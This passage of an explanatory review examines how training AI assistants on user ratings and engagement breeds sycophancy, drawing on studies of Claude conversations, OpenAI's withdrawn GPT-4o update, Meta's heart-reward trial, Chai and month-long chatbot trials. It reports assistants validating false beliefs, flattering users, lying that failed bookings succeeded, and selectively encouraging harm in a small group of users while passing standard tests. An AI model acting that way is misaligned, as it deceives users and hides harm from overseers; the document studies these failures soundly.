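The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from about a year, in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so differences in how generously people rate subjects such as love and coding don't fully explain it.

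Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. Some felt the words hadn't been theirs, or that they should have trusted their intuition. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own.

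Users who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, kept rating their conversations above average, even though many appeared to have acted on those beliefs. Some believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and others that a love interest was hiding their true feelings. They sent confrontational messages and ended relationships, and some lost money or became isolated. Claude had confirmed these beliefs, and most of the users still held them.

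Asking users again later wouldn't help much if they still hold a false belief they took from a conversation. A survey after a month would probably detect the regret of a man who had sent the wrong message to his sister. But a man who still believes that his colleagues are plotting against him would presumably still endorse the conversation that convinced him, because he hasn't noticed the harm. A researcher could detect it only by checking whether the belief was true or how his life was going.

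### What the ratings can't establish

These results don't show that people approved of advice, tried it and then changed their minds. The conversations with signs of regret are a different group from those with potential alone, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody asked the same people what they thought of the advice before and after trying it.

Signs of regret also help to define the low-rated group. Someone who tells Claude that it made them do stupid things is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings are almost inevitable. The ratings also don't measure how often advice turns out badly. Suppose 1,000 people send messages that Claude drafted, 200 regret it and 20 return to say so. Only those 20 would enter the low-rated group, and some of the other 180 might remain in the data as satisfied users. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual action distortion in about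 1 in 5,600 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, and they regard this rate as a lower bound.

The high ratings may also be partly circular. One mark of severe value judgement distortion potential is a user claiming to trust only Claude's ethical guidance, and some of the people whom the researchers identified as having adopted false beliefs had thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Users who write such things are evidently already pleased with the conversation.

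Users also choose which conversations to rate, so Anthropic thinks the sample probably overrepresents those that went very well or very badly. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but one possible reason is that models improved and people had fewer plain failures to complain about.

The ratings show fairly clearly that users don't mark these conversations down, so a company can't rely on thumbs ratings to detect this kind of harm. It is less certain that users prefer these conversations, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues did compare alternative answers, but they used a preference model in place of users.

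### Flattering advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's answer in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models, all since superseded, sided with the user, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The figure is a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, humans affirmed the person's actions or plans in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) with the same title gives this rate for each model, from 77% to 94%. The models' average is 87%, so the gap is 48 points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

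The 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the figures for three sets of questions. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts that the forum had condemned, so the human figure was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, and choosing at random would have given about 50%. The third set described harmful acts such as lying and forging a signature, and the models affirmed 47% of those on which they took a clear side.

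The advice requests are the most informative of the three, and they show that the models differed from humans mainly in how rarely they objected. Most answers took no clear side. Across all answers, including those, humans explicitly objected to the user's actions in 19% and the models in 2% to 7%. Humans explicitly approved in 12%, which is within the models' range of 11% to 40%. However, almost all the human answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and Reddit users may upvote bluntness that a friend would avoid.

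Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts. In one, a man tells his parents and siblings at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Participants then read a reply stating either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't.

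In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed one of their own real quarrels over eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving chatbot than with the disapproving one, on scales that run up to 7.

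| | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated the response as high quality | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the chatbot's competence | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trusted the chatbot's integrity | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Likely to use it again for such questions | +0.54 | +0.61 |

The replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human. Those participants trusted the reply more than the others did, but it influenced both groups' judgement about equally.

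Participants apparently didn't recognise the flattery. In the preprint, 7% of people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, about the same as the 8% who described the disapproving one that way. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always took the opposite side, and neither was a good adviser. The real quarrels were deliberately ambiguous, and nobody established who was right, so the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiments also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

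Cheng and colleagues also didn't follow up on the quarrels, so they show that people approve of advice that makes them less willing to make peace, but not that people later regret taking it. Regret seems quite likely if, say, the man with the pregnant wife refuses to apologise and his brother stops speaking to him. Some of the harm would fall on his sister-in-law, and even a later measure of his own satisfaction wouldn't include that.

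### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. This description comes from Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "It's people who choose the AI that agrees with them".

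People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

This fits a check by Cheng and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without the special instructions. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as their agreeing chatbot did, or slightly less often. For personal advice, the agreeing chatbot in these experiments was therefore fairly close to what people were getting from ordinary products.

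Participants reported learning more from the chatbot they liked less, but they may not have actually learned more, and Hall and Hart didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. Participants' longer replies are ambiguous too, because people who are contradicted may write more just to defend themselves. Still, participants' approval was a poor guide even to their own view of what they had gained.

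The result resembles that of the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, where people also felt better off with what they enjoyed less. But those readers were slightly more willing to return to the service that followed their ideal preferences, whereas Hall and Hart's participants were less willing to return to the chatbot that taught them more. Presumably people find it easier to forgive a dull article than a chatbot that questions their behaviour. Return visits, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed as a better signal than engagement, might then favour chatbots that flatter users. However, participants stated these intentions after a single conversation, and they might come to value a challenging chatbot over several weeks.

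Of these studies, only Hall and Hart's measured enjoyment, and it found that enjoyment and approval went together. The regretted messages are the most direct evidence that approval can differ from later endorsement. The evidence that approval can also differ from wellbeing is the money and relationships lost by people who kept their false beliefs. Both kinds of evidence come from small groups of conversations that the researchers found by looking for problems, so they show that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

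### Wanting to be told what to do

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings might also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Anthropic stresses that the users in these conversations weren't passive. They asked Claude what to do, what to write and whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. If they wanted somebody else to decide, and Claude did, their approval may have accurately reflected that they got what they wanted.

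People seem to hand over major decisions to AI. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The figures don't show how many of them regretted it.

Deferring to others is often sensible. Patients can defer to doctors without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic values or actions that conflict with a person's own values. The shy man may know that he writes badly when he is nervous. If he would still be glad a year later that Claude had written his message, then what he pursued did satisfy him, although a researcher would have been right to record the potential for a gap between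 the two.

Some users regretted the messages and wished they had relied on their own judgement, which counts against this reading in their case. But people are more likely to wish that when a message has been badly received. Somebody who happily lets Claude write to his sister may change his mind about delegating only because the message made her angry.

A wish to defer also can't explain why people prefer flattery. Both chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave verdicts, so a person who only wanted a verdict could have got one from either. Participants gave higher ratings to the one that agreed with them. Someone who asks an assistant "am I wrong?" and hears their own opinion repeated hasn't really deferred to anyone, even if they believe they received an independent judgement.

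## What happens to a model trained on user ratings or engagement

Users' preference for agreement can shape an assistant only if a company lets their reactions affect how it trains the model or which version it releases. In April 2025, OpenAI let user reactions affect both the training and the release of a version of ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update combines many small training changes that staff first test separately. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave.

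The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a model's training can each pass a test alone but fail together, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank answer 2 points ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs reward puts the flattering one 3 points ahead. Adding the thumbs reward at a weight of 0.6 gives the flattering answer 1.8 points, so the frank answer still wins by 0.2. Without the thumbs reward, cutting the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.8 is also harmless, because the frank answer still leads by 1.6. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, because its 1.8 points from the thumbs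 reward exceed the frank answer's lead of 1.6.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on some of ChatGPT's users. A version known as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

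The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, and that it prolonged conversations and validated the user too much. OpenAI says its testers felt a vague unease but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The company had no formal test for sycophancy before launch, and it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

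OpenAI had chosen updates this way before. According to release notes quoted by VentureBeat, it introduced an earlier version of GPT-4o after finding that users "tend to prefer" it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In the programmer Simon Willison's favourite example, ChatGPT called a Reddit user's plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and advised putting $30,000 into it (Willison, 2025). On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

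Both critics and defenders of training on approval can cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT‑4o as evidence. The company's side-by-side comparisons and data on return visits had all favoured that version, which it withdrew within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But defenders can reply that users recognised the flattery and rejected it faster than any regulator could have.

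It is unclear how much users changed their minds about HH, because nobody has published ratings from the same people before and after a few days of using it. Users may have enjoyed the first compliment but realized after many more that it meant nothing. They could also compare screenshots and see that HH praised everyone extravagantly. Or perhaps most users went on liking HH and a vocal minority didn't. Either way, the reversal came in large part from public complaints, not from the tests OpenAI had relied on.

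The complaints also led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it went back to a March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Anwar and colleagues' model of enrichment and temptation predicts a similar result, in which ratings remove crude flattery but leave the milder kind.

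A less validating model, GPT-5, became the default in August 2025, and some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of users, still used GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Some of them protested, but their loyalty doesn't show whether GPT-4o satisfied them. More evidence may emerge, since 42 state attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

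### Training for hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its update can't show what the thumbs reward did by itself. An experiment at Meta isolated a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta assistant's replies would get a heart emoji from users, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned live users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

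| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. It learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model sometimes said goodbye to people who had only just said hello, and the most heavily trained version said it repeatedly to users who typed gibberish.

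Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas rewarding long conversations would presumably lead to more. Critics who treat ratings and session length as the same bad incentive will mispredict how each affects an assistant.

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on comparisons by paid annotators, so its drop shows that annotators and the users who gave hearts favoured different answers, not that users came away worse off. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies that a user gave a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already like an assistant may both give hearts and stay, in which case training it to earn hearts wouldn't make anyone else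 stay.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Relationships were also among the subjects where Sharma and colleagues most often found a risk of disempowerment, so rewarding hearts influences a model most where users' approval is least reliable.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

An average across a million prompts can also hide what happens to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this using language models that played users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by 2026 standards and had already had safety training.

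In one setting, the assistant's tool for booking tickets failed. Simulated users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In another setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they rewarded it for agreeing.

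These results partly follow from the design, because the researchers had built users who approved of bad answers. The result was more surprising when only 2% of the therapy users approved of bad answers and the rest rewarded good advice. The assistant learned to recognise the 2% from the information it had about them, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in their conversations. A reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this assistant and the original.

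Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when it made up to 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

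OpenAI's update, less than six months later, showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users could contribute to sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The updated model, HH, flattered people indiscriminately, which is largely why the problem was so easy to see. If it had flattered only the 2% who never minded, users might not have posted mocking screenshots and OpenAI might not have rolled the update back.

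### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters, was rewarding engagement directly by 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how it did this without retraining the chatbot. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, a second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidate replies.

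The researchers compared three versions of the scoring model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and one whether both would happen. The researchers assigned new users to one of these versions or to a chatbot with no scoring model, and followed the users for 30 days.

| The scoring model favoured replies after which users would | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
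|---|---|---|
| Carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this reward may have favoured replies that were hard to leave unanswered over replies that made the app worth opening again. Rewarding return visits could therefore produce a rather different chatbot from rewarding long sessions, even though companies doing either would say they optimise for engagement.

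Chai also tried rewarding approval, using a scoring model designed to favor four-star ratings, the highest available. This lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Users already gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so there was little to learn from the ratings.

Irvine and colleagues describe longer conversations and higher retention as signs that users enjoyed the chatbot, but they did not measure wellbeing or later endorsement. The chatbot is also outdated, since it ran on GPT-J, an open model that predates ChatGPT. Developers have since moved from choosing between finished replies to choosing between whole model updates, as in *CharacterFlywheel*.

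### Selecting harder against a preference model

Best-of-N sampling is also a low-compute way to find out what an assistant would learn from a preference model. Selection is stronger when there are more candidates. If no scores tie, the highest-scoring of 4 answers is on average at the 80th percentile of everything the assistant might have written, and the highest-scoring of 32 is at the 97th.

Sharma and colleagues used this to test whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seemed to. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user invited such an answer, for instance by asking for a moral verdict, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. Another Claude model judged whether each answer was disempowering. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and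 harmless answers chose the best answer from groups of increasing size.

Suppose 30% of the answers to some prompt are disempowering, and the candidate that a preference model scores highest is picked. If the model always scored disempowering answers above the others, the chance of picking one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with 4 candidates and almost 100% with 32. If it always scored them below the others, the chance would be 0.3⁴, or under 1%, with 4 candidates. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the chance would stay at 30% however many candidates there were. The real preference model behaved much like this last case, with the rate changing little as the number of candidates grew.

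A likely explanation is that the preference model's training rewarded qualities that can conflict. When someone asks whether their partner is a bad person, a plain verdict looks helpful, while returning the question to the user looks more honest about how little the assistant knows. If each kind of answer wins some of the comparisons, it is hard to tell from a higher score which kind received it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that human preferences may also partly explain why the preference model sometimes chose disempowering answers when better ones were available.

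The preference model favored disempowerment much less than users' ratings would suggest, which is reassuring. But it didn't protect against disempowerment either, so an assistant that tended to give verdicts before this kind of training would probably still do so afterwards.

The test could understate or overstate a preference. The judge sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed the same, which would make a real preference harder to detect. It also sometimes separated answers with identical advice because one had added something like "but you know best", which could make a trivial difference look important. Choosing among 32 finished answers is also milder than training, which can gradually lead a model to answers it would rarely have written before.

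### What else goes into training

Developers now train models on more than the human comparisons used in RLHF. Sharma and colleagues write that training often includes artificial examples generated from a written specification or constitution, though human feedback still has a central role. Developers can also have another model judge answers, which is known as AI feedback. In maths and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and persuasive wording doesn't help faulty code pass its tests.

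Each of these weakens the link between users' approval and the assistant's behaviour. A flattering answer is rewarded overall only if it gains more from the user's reaction than it loses on the other signals. But the protection is uneven. Nobody can test advice about whether to leave a husband, so a thumbs reward with a small overall weight may still strongly influence personal advice. In April 2025, OpenAI already had a mixture of signals and a Model Spec that explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

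How a developer combines the signals also matters. In a weighted sum, enough hearts can outweigh a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest, as future work, counting hearts only if an answer is already helpful enough. A pointless goodbye would then get no reward for hearts, however many it was likely to attract.

AI feedback may add some independence from user approval, because what models write to be engaging differs markedly from what users vote for. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report this difference in *Too Good to Be Real?*. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When asked for higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among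 the real answers, those with more votes tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, and slightly less explicit reasoning.

The researchers also trained a simple predictor on the models' answers and used it to pick the most popular of four real answers to a question. It was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. So the answers the models wrote to be engaging were almost useless for predicting what readers voted for.

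This suggests that AI feedback could reduce the influence of users' taste for emotional answers. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues mainly tested what models write when asked to be engaging, and a model may reward something else when it acts as a judge. Forum readers who vote on answers to a stranger's question may also want something different from what the person asking wants. And an answer that disappoints voters isn't necessarily more satisfying. For example, someone who asks whether to apologise to their brother may find a numbered list of nine reasons no more helpful than flattery.

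### Asking after the outcome is known

If approval misleads because people give it too early, a developer could collect it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution but can't see the specifications and has to ask the chatbot. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the conversation when it ends. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the customer would do and how it would turn out, and the evaluator rates the conversation after learning whether the television has 8K.

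The evaluators in training were also language models. The researchers scored each outcome separately from the ratings:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys something that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- A customer who buys something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $400 and the customer pays $500, the score is 0.8.

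As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had 8K.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

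| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same at the end of each conversation, but gave them clearly different ratings once they learned what they had bought. A company that relied on the earlier ratings might have released the chatbot that misled its customers. In this task, approval was a good enough guide when it was collected after people knew the outcome.

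The second rating came only minutes after the first, but it was more useful because people had information they lacked when they gave the first.

The shopping task also suits the method unusually well. Participants were given a requirement rather than following their own wishes, and it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Flattery, by contrast, often involves no false claim that can be checked. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. The differences are in the expected direction but small, though both versions were trained only on shopping.

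After the April update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't say how it would measure it. Real outcomes take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to a particular answer. If someone cancels a subscription after 300 conversations, the cancellation gives little indication of which ones went wrong. Han and colleagues note that retention is much harder to predict from a model's replies than heart reactions are.

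Simulation avoids the wait. The model predicting the outcome also doesn't need access to what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't improve its score by making the future sound better than it is. But the simulated future has to be roughly right. A developer could probably simulate how a bank would respond to a business plan with a gap in its budget. Predicting whether a user's brother will accept an apology is much harder, and the simulation would rest largely on the user's account of the quarrel.

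## Whether repeated use changes what people want

The customers in the television experiment wanted 8K resolution both before and after they talked to the chatbot, so their later ratings were fairly easy to interpret. But someone who confides in a chatbot every day for a month may want different things by the end. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for such a change in a trial that measured liking and wanting separately (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

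### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the national population in age, gender and race. Each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbots were all versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences, while the cold ones stayed formal and impersonal.

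The researchers produced these differences by steering the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. From thousands of pairs of friendly and impersonal replies, the researchers calculated a direction in those numbers that separated the two styles. Adding that direction while the model wrote made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder. In tests with simulated users, asking a steered model to change its manner had little effect, whereas a model that had only a written instruction to be warm or cold often changed its manner when asked.

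The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal matters and half to debate British policy. The table compares people who used a warm chatbot with people who used a cold one on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 |
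| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The gap in engagement ratings between the warm and cold chatbots narrowed from 11 points to 4 over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people with a cold chatbot, who found it more engaging as they got used to it. Ratings of the warm chatbot dropped by only about 3 points. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by nearly 2 points a week.

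Warmth made no measurable difference to wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, and the margins of error rule out a difference of much more than 0.1 on either score.

The researchers then sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness at parting from it.

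| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, though in a far milder form. The 45% who both wanted and liked it more may simply have enjoyed it more as they got to know it.

### How well the trial measured wanting

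Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the sudden urges that Berridge calls wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, along with a paid activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. People often get sadder as something enjoyable comes to an end, without having wanted it more each day. Pay and timetable were the same for everyone, so they can't explain why sadness rose faster with warmer chatbots. But the difference was small, about 0.6 points a week between the unaltered model and the warmest version, and only just statistically significant.

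The researchers also set the timetable. Participants couldn't talk to the chatbot whenever they wanted, and they had to turn up even if they were bored with it to earn the full payment. The trial therefore couldn't show whether people would choose to open the app more often, which is probably the clearest sign of wanting it more.

One measure did involve a choice between finishing the study at once and spending unpaid time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% of participants said goodbye. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm chatbot than to a cold one. Many said goodbye even to the coldest version, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

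The rise in intentions is better evidence of a preference shift. The researchers randomly assigned participants to warm or cold chatbots and asked them before and after the month how likely they were to seek AI companionship. They can't easily tell whether warm chatbots raised people's interest or cold ones lowered it, but either would be a change in what people want. Talking about personal matters instead of policy made an even larger difference, 7.5 points.

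To find out whether this took repeated use, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered the same question about a month later. Warmth had no significant effect on their intentions. However, people in the main trial answered on the day of their last conversation, so the difference could come from how many conversations people had or from how recent the last one was. People who had talked for a month were also twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked once, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

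The 23% figure counts everyone whose liking fell and whose wanting rose, however slightly, including people who used cold chatbots. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. That implies rates of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. Combining a warm chatbot with personal conversations had a larger effect, with one more person in every 11 showing the pattern.

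Finally, these chatbots differed in warmth because they were steered, not because they were trained on approval, so the trial bears on such training only if approval would push a model towards warmth. The first-day ratings suggest it would, since a company that compared the versions after one conversation would overestimate the appeal of the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was roughly halfway between the unaltered Llama and the moderately warm version, which people found the most engaging and became most attached to. Developers may have made their models friendlier for reasons other than user approval. Warmth also isn't the same as flattery, though steering Llama to be warmer made it considerably more sycophantic.

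### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that tested flattery more directly, with 3,075 adults in the United States. The longest study had 1,364 participants in four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with GPT-4o, in a version that agreed with the first group, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the third. The fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

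Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. They still preferred people, but by 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70). They spent about as much time with others as before, so any change was in how they felt about that time rather than how much of it they sought.

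The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, but it isn't clear whether the shift grew, so it could reflect a quick judgement that this chatbot was pleasant to consult rather than a slower change in taste. The result on satisfaction is also tentative. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it only as an exploratory measure, and three of their four main measures showed no effect: how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own views, and how favourably they rated themselves. The group without a chatbot didn't fill in the weekly surveys, so the neutral chatbot might have raised satisfaction, rather than the agreeing chatbot having lowered it.

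Ibrahim and colleagues offer a plausible account of how flattery might change what people want from each other. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the agreeing chatbot, the difference was only 0.13. The smaller this difference was, the less satisfied people were with their social lives, as if their friends were falling short of a standard set by the chatbot. In a separate study of 592 people, a single agreeable conversation made participants expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

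Suppose a man argues with his brother and would normally talk it over with a friend. If talking to a chatbot leaves him feeling he has talked enough, he may not call the friend. He still likes the friend as much as ever, but he wants to call less often. Three weeks may be too short for that to show up in the hours people spend together.

In the last study, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The agreeing version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. They hadn't spent weeks with it, so their choices show what people pursue from the start. Training on such choices would favour the agreeing version even if repeated use never changed what people want.

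### Why one trial found growing understanding and the other found less

In their American study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better understood as the weeks went by, while Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in their British trial. Much of this conflict must come from something that the groups within each study had in common, rather than from one team studying flattery and the other warmth. Feeling understood rose even with the neutral chatbot in the American study, and it fell with all versions, including the cold ones, in the British trial.

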